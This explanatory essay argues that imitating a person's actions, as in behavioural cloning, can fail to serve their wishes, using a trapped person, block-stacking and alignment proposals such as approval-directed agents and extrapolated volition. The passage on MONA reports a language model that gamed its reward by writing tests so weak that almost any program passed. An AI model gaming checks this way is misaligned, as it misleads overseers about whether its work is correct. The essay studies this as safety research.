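# Why imitating a person's actions fails as a proxy for their wishes: the burning building and the heavy weight

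## The trapped person, the heavy weight and the machine that copies

Engineers often train machines to do useful tasks by imitation. They record a person doing a task and train the machine to reproduce the actions, so nobody has to write down what the task is for. Some AI safety researchers have also looked at imitation as a precaution, reasoning that a machine which only does what its user would do is unlikely to do anything terrible. In both uses, the person's actions stand in for their wishes.

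The trapped-person case is a thought experiment in which imitating a person's actions fails to serve their wishes. A person in a burning building pushes at a weight too heavy for them. A much stronger machine copies the push with only as much force as the person used, and the person stays trapped.

### The case in numbers

A heavy weight blocks the only way out of the building, and moving it takes 1,500 newtons of force. (Holding up a one-kilogram bag of flour takes about ten.) The person can exert at most 300 newtons, and the machine beside them can exert 3,000.

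Suppose the machine is an action copier, which chooses its actions to match what the person does or would do. The person pushes with 300 newtons, so the machine pushes with 300 newtons in the same direction. Together they exert 600 newtons, which is 900 too few to move the weight, and the person burns. The machine could have moved the weight alone using half its strength, or with 1,200 newtons while the person pushed too.

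Friction makes the result worse than it may sound, because a heavy object on a floor doesn't move at all until the push on it reaches a certain force. The copier doubles the person's push, but the combined push is still too weak, so the person gains nothing.

Copying can still help with other weights. Had this one needed 500 newtons, the copier would have saved the person's life. In general it makes the difference for weights that need more than 300 newtons and at most 600. The person and the machine at full strength could together shift anything up to 3,300. Between 600 and 3,300 there is a wide band of weights where rescue is possible and a single copier does not bring it about, and the weight in the story falls in that band. (Four copiers, each adding 300 newtons to the person's own push, would just about do it. That is an odd way to raise 1,500 newtons when any one of the four could supply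 twice as much.)

The natural alternative to the action copier is a goal-inferring helper, a machine that estimates what the person is trying to achieve and pursues that goal by its own means. It would infer from the push that the person is trying to get out, and would push with 1,200 newtons or more.

The example of the trapped person has no known author. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) about what an advanced AI should take humanity to want, includes a related puzzle about a man and two boxes, but not the trapped person. Yudkowsky's story about a device that grants wishes is also a different example, though it is easy to confuse with this one because both are set in a burning building.

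### Actions, outcomes and preferences

An action is what someone does, here a push of a certain force in a certain direction. An outcome is the state of the world afterwards, here an open or blocked exit. The same action can have different outcomes, since a push of 300 newtons clears an empty crate out of the way but does not move the weight in the story. The machine might also reach the same outcome through different actions, freeing the person with a lever or by going through the wall.

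A preference here means a ranking of outcomes. The trapped person prefers an open exit to a blocked one. They don't care about pushing with 300 newtons, and would happily push harder, or not push at all, if that got them out. In some other activities, people care about the action itself. Someone who teaches a robot to dance wants the movements, so a faithful copy is exactly what they asked for.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagines a planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer traffic accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer, so they demand opposite actions. A machine that copied a Dexter would keep to the right even if driving on the left better served the Dexter's underlying wish to save lives.

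The puzzle of the two boxes also depends on a mistaken belief. One box, A or B, contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A, but the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B despite his request, and describes in several ways what goes wrong if a helper simply hands him A. One is that Fred would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. Another is that he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and picked A only because of his guess.

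The trapped person's case is harder to fix than Fred's because they need not be wrong about anything. They may know exactly how heavy the weight is and push anyway because there is nothing else to try. More information would correct Fred's choice, but the trapped person would still push with 300 newtons. The other diagnosis of Fred's case also applies here. The person wants to get out, and pushes only because they have no other way to do it.

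A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The person's policy includes not only this push but also what they would do if the weight were lighter or a window were open. A policy usually suits the body of whoever has it. Pushing with 300 newtons is the best response to the weight for a person who can't push harder. It is nearly useless for a machine that can push with 3,000 newtons, but a machine that copies actions would still do it, because it copies the action without the circumstances that made it sensible.

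### Why anyone would build an action copier

Described this way the action copier sounds like a design nobody would choose. In fact its closest real counterpart is a standard method in robotics called behavioural cloning, which means training a machine to predict and reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Liu, in *Imitation Learning*, a set of notes on a Stanford course, treats the basic version as a problem of making an average error small:

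$$E(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i\big)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments, each pairing a situation $s_i$ with the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took in it. The machine's policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers to make $E$, the average squared error, as small as possible. This brings the machine's actions in the recorded situations close to the demonstrator's, but the formula does not account for what happened after each action.

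That omission is a large part of the attraction. The main alternative is to write a reward function, a score for how good each result is, and good ones are hard to write. Even for the fire, "exit clear" is an incomplete statement of the goal, because a machine could clear the exit by bringing the ceiling down. The demonstrator takes such things into account without listing them, and a machine that copies the demonstrator benefits. Liu describes behavioural cloning as simple and scalable, and as a way to avoid reward design altogether.

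Demonstrations are also fairly easy to get. People produce them in the ordinary course of driving and writing. For robots, engineers can move the arm through the task by hand, steer it with a joystick or virtual-reality headset, or have an operator work a matching device that the robot follows. Videos of people are harder to use because human and robot bodies differ in shape and in how they move, which roboticists call the embodiment gap. The trapped-person case has an embodiment gap too, but only in strength, and the person dies because the machine can easily reproduce the push and does so.

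Another attraction of imitation is safety. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's blog, considers a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its chief merit is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A user who would never plot to take over the world can be confident that the copycat won't either, for a reason anybody can follow. Christiano thinks the idea is more sensible than it first looks, but he rejects it as seriously flawed. His main objection concerns machines that cannot match a human exactly, and the machine in the fire does not have that problem.

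The copier in the burning building keeps the copycat's promise to do nothing the person wouldn't do. But a person might not do something because they are unwilling or because they are unable. They wouldn't set fire to the neighbours' house because the idea would horrify them, whereas they wouldn't push with 1,200 newtons because they aren't strong enough. The promise is reassuring because it rules out things the user would refuse to do, but it also rules out things the user is merely too weak to do.

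The training formula has the same flaw. Suppose the recorded action is a push of 300 newtons, and the error is the square of the difference from that push. A machine that also pushes with 300 newtons has an error of zero. One that does nothing has an error of 90,000. One that pushes with 1,200 newtons and frees the person has an error of 810,000, nine times the error for doing nothing.

A more accurate copy would not help. Engineers who work with behavioural cloning worry that small mistakes will carry the machine into situations its recordings don't cover, where it will make more of them. Liu gives the standard estimate, in which a small error rate per step can produce a total error that grows with the square of the number of steps. In the fire, the machine copies the person without error and still fails, because of what Liu treats as the method's core limitation, that it cannot reliably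 improve on the demonstrator.

### The argument

The claim disputed here is that a machine serves a person's wishes by doing what the person does. A proxy is something measurable used in place of the thing one cares about, as schools use exam marks in place of learning. A machine that copies a person's actions uses the match between its actions and theirs as a proxy for the person getting what they want.

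1. The person wants to get out of the building.
2. They push at the weight with 300 newtons, the most they can manage.
3. A machine that does what the person does also pushes with 300 newtons.
4. The weight needs 1,500 newtons, so it stays where it is and the person burns.
5. The machine could have pushed with 1,200 newtons or more, which would have freed the person at no cost they care about.
6. A machine that leaves a wish unfulfilled, when it could have fulfilled it at no cost the person cares about, has not served that wish.
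7. Therefore, doing what a person does is not always a way of serving their wishes.

Premises 1 and 5 are true by stipulation, because the storyteller decides what the person wants and what drawbacks a harder push would have. Nobody gives a real machine this information. That matters a great deal for the goal-inferring helper, but having the information wouldn't help the copier, which would push with 300 newtons even if it had a full and accurate account of the person's wishes.

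Premise 6 is about whether the machine served the person's wish, not whether anyone should blame it. The premise may seem too demanding, since the copier can seem to have done its share, as a neighbour would have by pushing as hard as the person did. But the neighbour, unlike the machine, would not be holding back 3,000 newtons of force.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. It takes "doing what the person does" to mean exerting the same force. A defender of imitation could reply that the machine should copy something else, such as the person's effort. The person is pushing as hard as they can, and a machine that pushed as hard as it could would free them. This reply has some merit, but it gives up the claim in its simplest form, because somebody now has to decide which features of the person's behaviour the machine should copy, and a recording of the push isn't enough to decide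 that.

The example shows that copying a person's actions doesn't always serve their wishes, but it doesn't show how often copying fails. Copying works well when the demonstrator is good at the task and the machine has roughly the same abilities. A competent driver's steering, for example, gets the car to its destination whether the driver or a machine turns the wheel. Liu calls behavioural cloning "often the first practical baseline".

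Behaviour can still be evidence of what people want. In the story the push is very good evidence, because it is directed at the thing blocking the exit and takes all the person's strength. The action copier's mistake is to treat the push as a pattern to reproduce. *Learning Robot Objectives*, a robotics paper from 2017, shows how a machine can use a push differently. A robot is carrying someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, so high that the mug would break if it slipped. The person reaches over and pushes the arm. The robot does not fully know the task's objective, so it treats the push as evidence about that objective and changes its plan accordingly. The results of a user study suggested that robots that learned in this way did the task better, and that people needed less effort to correct them.

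## Four things that copying a person could mean

The argument's third premise, that a machine which does what the person does will also push with 300 newtons, takes copying in its narrowest sense. Engineers use the word more loosely. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that some tasks require the demonstrator's exact path, while others allow a different path to a similar end result.

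A defender of imitation can therefore ask for a better kind of copy. The machine could match the person's push, multiply it, do what the person would do if they controlled the machine's body, or do what the person would tell it to do.

### The push, matched or multiplied

Matching the push fails outright, as in the original story, because the machine detects only the push's direction and force, not its purpose.

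Multiplying the push is an obvious repair, and some powered exoskeletons (robotic frames worn on the body) already work this way. Thomas, Coholich and Sentis (2019), in *Compliance Shaping for Control of Strength Amplification Exoskeletons with Elastic Cuffs*, describe a type that sits between the wearer and the object. It measures the force the wearer applies to it and adds more, so that the object receives a much larger push. If the person pushes with force $F$ and the machine adds $g$ times as much, the total is

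$$F_{\text{total}} = F + gF = (1 + g)F$$

The number $g$ is the gain. With $F$ at 300 newtons, a gain of 4 is just enough, since 300 + 4 × 300 = 1,500. The defender of imitation suggested earlier that the machine copy the person's effort instead of their force. That means a gain of 10, because the machine's full strength is ten times the person's.

Existing exoskeletons come close to supplying enough force. *A Complex Stiffness Human Impedance Model with Customizable Exoskeleton Control* (2020) reports tests in which an exoskeleton supplied between 2.83 and 2.99 times the wearer's own torque, or turning force, during quick back-and-forth movements. The same group's earlier design supplied only about 1.5 times the wearer's torque, during slower movement. A gain of 3 would bring the combined push in the fire to 1,200 newtons, 300 short of what is needed.

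Higher gains make an exoskeleton harder to keep stable. When the frame moves, it presses on the wearer's arm, the sensor picks up that pressure, and the frame amplifies it. Thomas and colleagues eased the problem by putting a spring between the frame and the cuff on the wearer's forearm. General Electric had more trouble in the 1960s with Hardiman, an exoskeleton meant to let its wearer lift 340 kilograms. The full machine moved so violently that nobody ever switched it on with a person inside.

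Even a perfectly stable exoskeleton would multiply a push in the wrong direction. Suppose sliding the weight left clears the exit, but sliding it right jams it under a pipe, and in the smoke the person pushes right. Alone, they do no harm because their 300 newtons won't move the weight, but an exoskeleton with a gain of 4 would let them jam it.

Somebody also has to choose the gain. A weaker person who can push with only 200 newtons would need a gain of 6.5 to move the same weight. A designer could set the gain high enough for anyone, but then the machine would also multiply the force of a hand laid on somebody's shoulder. The right gain depends on what the push is for, which can't be determined from its force and direction alone. If the person faints, the push falls to zero, so the machine exerts no force at any gain.

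If moving the weight takes 6,000 newtons, no gain is high enough. *Modeling and Loop Shaping of Single-Joint Amplification Exoskeleton with Contact Sensing* (2018) notes that once an exoskeleton's motor reaches its force limit, the actual amplification falls. In the fire, the machine reaches its limit of 3,000 newtons at a gain of 10. A weight this heavy has to be levered or cut. The machine could lever it with a bar whose long arm is at least twice the length of its short arm, but the person is pushing, and the machine only multiplies what the person does.

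### The person at the machine's controls

Christiano's copycat was never meant to match its user's muscles. On Arbital, he takes up the question of what it means for a user to be "in the AI's situation", and answers it by imagining the user operating the machine by remote control. The user goes on doing what is in their interest, but their choices now take the form of commands to the machine. As a formula, the copycat's policy is

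$$\pi(a \mid o) = P(\text{the person at the controls would command } a \mid \text{the sensors read } o)$$

So the machine takes action $a$, given sensor readings $o$, exactly as often as the person would have commanded it.

This is the best reply to the original counterexample. A trapped person in control of a body that can exert 3,000 newtons wouldn't stop at 300. They would push harder until the weight moved, and a machine that predicts this correctly does the same. The third premise is then false, so the argument fails against this kind of copying. Fainting also no longer matters, since the machine can still estimate what the person would have done while conscious.

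Christiano answers two early objections. The first is that the person may perceive things the machine can't, such as heat on their skin. He replies that the machine can make the best prediction its sensor readings allow. The second is that predicting what a human would do is a roundabout way to solve a problem. He replies that ordinary AI techniques can help with the prediction. For example, if a person is going to follow a plan, a planning algorithm may help work out which one.

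In the fire, the machine needs an estimate of what the person is trying to achieve. Nobody has recorded this person in a body with ten times their strength, so their past pushes alone give the machine little reason to expect a push of 1,500 newtons. The remote-control copier therefore contains much of the goal-inferring helper. The copier differs at the last step, where it looks for the means the person would choose rather than the best means to the goal.

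That difference matters when the person lacks knowledge that the machine has. Say the weight takes 6,000 newtons to move, and a cupboard on the far wall hides a second exit. The exit is on a floor plan in the machine's memory, but the person has never heard of it. At the controls, they would drive the machine against the weight with all its strength. A faithful copier does the same, and the person burns. A helper that infers the person's goal would move the cupboard so they could leave by the second exit.

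Christiano's answer about sensors covers a person who perceives more than the machine. Here the machine has information that the person lacks, and using a floor plan to predict the person's behaviour doesn't tell them what the plan shows. A screen at the controls could display it, but the machine may have thousands of other facts about the building. Somebody has to choose which ones to display, and they can't choose sensibly without some idea of what the person wants.

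The person may also control the robot badly. Christiano concedes that robotic control systems routinely perform tasks that a person steering the robot by hand would find very difficult. *RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) addresses a mild version of this problem in robots that learn from remote-controlled demonstrations. Even experienced operators may move a robot slowly to avoid mistakes, and a robot trained on the recordings can copy their pace, even in open space where it could safely go faster.

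Their remedy is to speed up the recordings before training. They cut each one into short stretches and use a language model to set a speed for each stretch, up to double the original, based on the task, the scene and the motion. On three tasks with a real robot arm, robots trained this way succeeded at least as often as robots trained with rival speed-up methods, and finished sooner when they succeeded. The operators controlled the robot's own body, as Christiano's reading requires, but the researchers still had to add the idea that faster is better.

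### Whether a copy can beat the original

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, writes in *What is ambitious value learning?* that imitation learning would at best match human performance. He contrasts it with learning what people care about, which a more capable machine could then pursue better than they could. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also say that imitators are not generally meant to outperform their demonstrators, though they cover some methods that try to improve on poor demonstrations.

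How much this limits the machine depends on what it copies. If it copies the person's push, it can push only as hard as they can. If it copies what the person would do at its controls, it can use all of its own strength but has only their knowledge and skill.

A machine that copies many people at once can do better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at a level of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about the same level, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

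An exact copy could not have done this, and the proof is short. Suppose $k$ players supply the games in equal shares. Write $f_i$ for the way player $i$ chooses moves, and $R(f_i)$ for how well those moves score on average. A perfect copy of the whole collection, $\bar f$, plays each move as often as the players together do, so its score is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

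An average can't exceed the largest number in it. The chess models beat their players because the researchers had them almost always play the move they rated most likely, instead of playing each move as often as people do. This works like a majority vote, which removes many of the weak players' blunders because they tend to blunder in different ways.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same effect with invented facts. They trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only a fifth of the facts, and the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This required the experts' errors to be independent of one another. The paper describes two other ways a model can do better than its sources. If people talk mostly about what they know, more of the training text on each subject comes from people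 who are right about it. A model can also combine facts that no single person knows all of.

A machine that had learned from everyone who ever worked in the building might have learned about the exit behind the cupboard from the caretaker. Or one employee might know that the cupboard hides a passage and another that the passage leads to the street, and the machine could combine the two facts. If nobody knows anything of the kind, copying more people won't help. Nor will it provide more strength. If no one in a crowd can push with more than 300 newtons, neither the average push nor the most common one will exceed that. A machine that follows a majority is also no longer doing what this particular person would do.

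In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano grants that an imitation method published by Abbeel and Ng in 2004 can never outperform its expert. But he argues that the expert being imitated can use AI systems, so the resulting performance "can radically exceed human capabilities". For example, one AI might handle a robot's basic motions while a person directs it through a complex task, and the recordings would then train a second AI to string the motions together. Christiano suspects that this approach can make full use of whatever abilities AI has, though he calls this a big open question.

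Another of his posts, Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, shows why the trapped person would need the help. It describes a training scheme in which a person performs a task in a way the machine can imitate. The machine learns only what lies in the "intersection" of their abilities. If the person can move only by walking and the machine only by crawling, the intersection contains no way to move. The trapped person can't clear the exit unaided, so the machine has no successful demonstration to learn from.

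If the person has an assistant that works the machine's arms and mentions the cupboard, the assistant supplies the step that saves their life. To mention the cupboard rather than the age of the wiring, the assistant needs some estimate of what the person wants. The copier can do without its own estimate only because the assistant has already made one.

### What the person would approve of

People can often recognise a good move that they could not have made or thought of. In a post about what he calls act-based agents, also on Arbital, Christiano describes an imitator as a machine that takes the action its user would tell it to take. He compares it with the approval-directed agent, which takes the action the user would most approve of. Telling the machine what to do requires the user to come up with the action, whereas approving only requires them to judge it.

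Arbital's *Approval directed agents* gives the definition, using an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For each possible action $a$, Arthur estimates the rating $r_H(a)$ that Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_H(a)\,]$$

Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, because the machine can estimate the ratings he would give. This helps in a burning building, where the trapped person doesn't have a few hours to think but the machine can estimate what they would say if they did. A push of 300 newtons would get a low rating, a push of 1,500 newtons would get a high one, and knocking out the pillar that holds up the ceiling would get a very low one. If moving the weight took 6,000 newtons, the person would also approve of the machine cutting through it, even with a tool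 they could never have operated by remote control.

Hugh's ratings need to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by giving a very bad rating to driving onto a bridge that will collapse. If that rating is −1,000, the expected rating of driving drops to about −9, and Arthur does better to stay put even if Hugh marks him down slightly for excessive caution.

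Arthur's performance has a harder limit, which Christiano describes as "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good instead of the moves that are good. With the hidden exit, this could be fatal. Someone who has never seen the floor plan would think a machine was wasting their last minute if it turned away from the only door they can see and started dragging a cupboard off the wall, so they would rate the action badly.

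In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) put a similar idea into practice at Google DeepMind. Their training method has an overseer score each step by how useful they expect it to be, and later outcomes don't affect that step's reward. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the whole sequence, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it scored lower in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

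The drawback is much the one Christiano describes. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have produced it, because no overseer would have seen the point in advance. Likewise, the person in the fire wouldn't see the point of dragging the cupboard aside. Farquhar and colleagues do say that MONA can achieve more than imitation learning, though they don't recommend it for today's systems.

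Christiano thinks approval can still be useful because the hypothetical overseer can think for much longer than would be practical in real life, and use powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. The AI itself can also advise them. A trapped person with these advantages would learn about the exit and approve of moving the cupboard. But the approval guiding the machine then comes from someone better informed than the person actually pushing at the weight.

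### If they knew more

Yudkowsky had already built a proposal on such improved versions of people. He describes humanity's extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. The proposal combines the wishes of everyone alive, but the method starts with individuals, as in the example of Fred and his two boxes.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, has a more everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator, but there is none, so you bring lemonade because you think they would have asked for it if they had seen inside. The page lists three ways to extrapolate, each of which also applies to the fire. The first is to give the person more knowledge, such as where the second exit is.

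The second is to let them consider more arguments or think for longer. Suppose a steel bar is lying on the floor in plain view. If the person used it as a lever, with the long arm five times the length of the short arm, they could move the original 1,500-newton weight with their own 300 newtons, and with more time they might have realized this. The third is to give them more self-knowledge and self-control. Someone in a panic may keep pushing at a blocked door even though they know about the other exit.

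In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which has a different burning building example, Yudkowsky shortens the instruction to "grant whatever I ought to have wished for." He writes that some genies can safely be told this. With any other genie, no wish is safe unless the genie is too weak or too stupid to do much.

It is difficult to decide how far to extrapolate a person's wishes. Yudkowsky calls the distance short if the person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once somebody explained it, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. The wish to use the second exit is a very short distance away, since the trapped person would agree on hearing "there's a door behind that cupboard." He thinks that someone helping a friend should stop where the friend would no longer readily agree. If the trapped person hears about the other exit and answers that they must get through this one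 because their child is behind it, the helper should accept that answer.

Christiano has a similar worry about his hypothetical overseer. Someone who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities, or convinced that they were living in a simulation, so he is more comfortable asking what a person would say after a few hours. Arbital's later page describes even phrases like "know more" as complicated and value-laden, and says the whole scheme is far too difficult for a first attempt at building an advanced AI.

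With enough of these improvements, the counterexample no longer applies, and copying a person does serve their wishes. Someone who knew every relevant fact, thought clearly and had the machine's body would choose whatever served their wishes best. But no one can record what such a person does. The push of 300 newtons was attractive as a proxy because a machine could measure it. To work out what the improved person would do, the machine has to start from what the real person wants, and the proxy was supposed to make knowing that unnecessary.

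## When the machine cannot make an exact copy

The machine in the burning building copies the person's push perfectly and still fails, because its objective is wrong. Most real robots, by contrast, can't copy the person exactly, however good the recording is, because their arms are slower than a human arm or bend in different places.

Christiano's main objection to the copycat is that an inexact copy can be far worse than an exact one. A robot may be able to do a job, imitate a person who does it well as closely as it can, and still never do the job.

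### A robot that stacks blocks slowly

Christiano's Arbital essay against mimicry gives the example of a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses when they add the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

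Everybody wants the robot to stack the blocks in 10 seconds, but the person never does that. The person either stacks them in 3 seconds, which is too fast for the robot, or drops them. Dropping the blocks is the only thing they both do, so a robot that copies the person exactly would drop them.

Suppose the engineers train the robot to maximise the chance that it and the person do the same thing on a given trial. If the robot stacks the blocks slowly, that chance is zero. If it drops them every time, it matches the person in the 5% of trials where the person also drops them, so the robot scores best by always failing.

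Or suppose they train it to fool a judge, who watches one trial and guesses whether the robot or the person was stacking. A slow stack gives the robot away at once. Against a robot that always fails, the judge should guess "robot" after a collapse and "person" after a quick stack. If half the trials are the robot's, the judge is then wrong only about the person's own collapses, or 2.5% of the time. That is a poor disguise, but the robot has no better one. (A robot that stacked slowly 95% of the time and failed 5% would fool this judge equally often. If the judge must also say how sure they are, the robot that always fails is harder to detect.)

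### The same result from KL divergence

KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write $Q(x)$ for how often the robot does $x$ and $P(x)$ for how often the person does it. The divergence from robot to human is

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

For each thing the robot does, this measure takes the logarithm of how many times more often the robot does it than the person does. It then averages those logarithms over everything the robot does. The result, in units called nats, is zero when the two behave identically and large when the robot spends its time on things the person rarely does. The action copier in the fire gets a perfect score of zero.

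A robot that always drops the blocks does with probability 1 what the person does with probability 0.05, so its score is

$$1 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.05} = \ln 20 \approx 3.0 \text{ nats}$$

If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, even once in a million trials, the divergence is infinite, because the formula divides by the person's probability of stacking them slowly, which is zero. Always failing is therefore the only policy with a finite divergence.

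The infinity may look like a technicality, since nobody can be sure that a person would never take 10 seconds. So give the person a 1 in 10,000 chance of a slow success, at the expense of their quick ones. If the robot stacks slowly a fraction $q$ of the time and otherwise fails, its divergence is

$$q \ln\frac{q}{0.0001} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.05}$$

This is smallest when the robot does the two things it can do in the same proportion as the person does them:

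$$q = \frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.05} \approx 0.002$$

The best copy now stacks the blocks about 0.2% of the time. A robot that always stacked them would score 9.2 nats, about three times as bad as one that always failed. The best copy would succeed more often than it failed only if the person stacked the blocks slowly more often than they dropped them.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the engineers could also measure it from human to robot, which averages over what the person does. They do this in effect whenever they train a model to give the recorded actions the highest possible probability. The person stacks in 3 seconds 95% of the time and the robot never does, so the sum contains the term $0.95 \ln(0.95/0)$. This term is infinite whatever the robot's policy, so the measure can't rank policies. Pretending that the robot has some tiny fixed chance of a quick success makes the scores finite,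 but the best-scoring policy is again to always fail, because slow stacks never appear in the person's record and so don't improve the score.

Christiano concludes that a machine that can't copy its user exactly is no longer guaranteed to avoid doing things the user wouldn't do. He adds that the user shouldn't want that guarantee, because it would rule out stacking the blocks slowly, which the user wouldn't do. The machine's behavior will depend on how it approximates an objective it can't meet.

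### Comparing results instead of movements

The obvious repair is to ignore the movements and the time, and compare only the state of the blocks at the end. The person leaves a standing stack 95% of the time and a collapsed pile 5% of the time. The robot can match these rates at its own pace, which gives a divergence of zero. But a perfect match requires it to drop the blocks on purpose one time in twenty, and a robot that never dropped them would score slightly worse, at 0.05 nats. The engineers could remove this small defect by having the robot aim for the person's most common result.

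In the fire, the person never clears the exit, so a machine that matches their results leaves it blocked too. Because the person has no chance of clearing it, giving the machine any chance would make the divergence between their results infinite.

A machine that reproduces the result of a person's push does even worse than one that copies the push itself. A copied push would at least shift a 500-newton weight. But the person cannot move that weight alone, so a machine that reproduces their result must stand still and let them burn.

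Comparing results helps with the blocks because the person usually succeeds and because somebody has decided that time doesn't matter. On a moving conveyor belt, a stack that took 10 seconds might be as useless as a collapsed one. And if the person is building towers for a toddler who likes to see them fall, the robot should copy the collapses.

The same choice turns up inside more sophisticated methods. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study machines that cannot replicate an expert everywhere. They treat training as a game. The robot chooses a policy $\pi$, and an opponent chooses, from a set $R$ of possible reward functions, the one on which the robot falls furthest behind the expert:

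$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r \in R}\; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r)$$

Here $J$ is the average reward a policy earns and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. For a self-driving car, the set might include rewards for staying in the middle of the lane and for obeying the speed limit.

Suppose the set for the blocks contains one reward, a point for a stack that is standing at the end. The expert averages 0.95, a robot that always stacks gets 1 and a robot that always fails gets 0, so the robot learns to stack. Now suppose the set also contains a second reward, a point for a stack that is standing after 3 seconds. The robot is too slow to ever earn it, so the opponent can always choose that reward. The robot then falls 0.95 behind the expert whether it stacks slowly or drops everything, so it no longer has a reason to stack.

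In the fire, the machine frees the person if its set of rewards contains only "the exit is clear". If the set also contains "the exit is blocked", the machine does best by copying the person, because it then scores the same as they do on both rewards. Freeing them would score one point less than they do on "the exit is blocked". For the machine to free the person, someone has to remove that reward from the set, and the only good reason to remove it is already knowing that the person wants to get out.

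Christiano suggests falling back on maximisation, even when the goal is imitation. The machine could work out what results the person wants and maximise those, or it could maximise a human rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater would presumably score slow stacking highly, because they know what the stacking is for. He calls this the only response that anyone really understood at the time, though he still hoped to find a way to fix direct imitation without the problems maximisation brings.

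### How robots copy bodies unlike their own

Roboticists have long worked on the problem of mapping a human body onto a robot's, known as the correspondence problem. *DIRIGENt* (2025), a paper on robots that imitate human movement, describes one approach, which is to minimize the difference between the person's joints and the robot's.

Copying a person's joint movements makes little sense for some robots. A soft robotic hand, for example, bends in places where a human hand has no joints. *Functional Force-Aware Retargeting from Virtual Human Demos to Soft Robot Policies* (2026) calls direct imitation of joint movements "ill-posed" when the bodies differ this much, and adds that a similar shape isn't enough to capture what the movement was for.

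Newer methods keep one feature of the demonstration and let the robot change the others. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) describes a method that keeps the path of a movement but replaces its timing. The new timing is based on the pace of human movement, which can require more speed or force than the robot's motors allow, so the method also needs a controller that keeps the robot within those limits. Christiano's block-stacker also needs to be free to change the timing, so that it can follow the person's path but take 10 seconds.

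In *X-Sim*, Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025) keep the motion of the objects and discard the motion of the person's hand. They make 3D scans of the scene and objects, track each object's position and rotation through a video of a person doing the task, and build a simulation of the scene. The robot learns by trial and error in the simulation, earning reward for bringing each object closer to its next position in the video, regardless of how it moves its arm. They then use the successful runs to train a policy that controls the real robot from camera images.

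The tests covered five tasks, such as putting a shoe on a rack, with ten trials each. On average, the robot got about 30% further through the tasks than robots trained with rival methods. One rival method had the robot replay the path of the person's hand relative to the object. It did well on kitchen tasks, where a person and a robot move in similar ways, but failed on tabletop tasks, where the robot's arm couldn't physically follow the hand's path.

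X-Sim would not help the trapped person. In a video of them, the weight never moves, so the machine's goal would be to keep it where it already is. The method also rewards the machine for moving its gripper close to the object. The machine would therefore go up to the weight and leave it in place.

In April 2026, Gupta, Salunkhe and Billard published a method they call kinematic intelligence in *Science Robotics*. *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (2026), an account from EPFL, the Swiss university where they work, describes the method. The researchers use motion-capture equipment to record a person placing, pushing and throwing objects, then convert the recordings into general movement strategies. They also classify the physical limits of different robot designs, including how far the joints can turn and which positions the robot must avoid to stay stable. The software then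 fits each strategy to each robot's limits.

In the researchers' main demonstration, a person pushed a wooden block off a conveyor belt onto a workbench, placed it on a table and threw it into a basket. Three different commercial robots then carried out the sequence, each doing some of the steps, and still completed it when the researchers reassigned the steps. Robert Platt, a roboticist at Northeastern University who did not co-write the paper, called the work a "breakthrough" in Michigan Public's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (2026). He also noted that roboticists disagree about the best way to make effective robots.

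Gupta's team had to know a lot about the robots but had to work out very little about what the person wanted, because the person showed them a block ending up in a basket. The person trapped in the burning building has not escaped, so their actions don't show the outcome they want.

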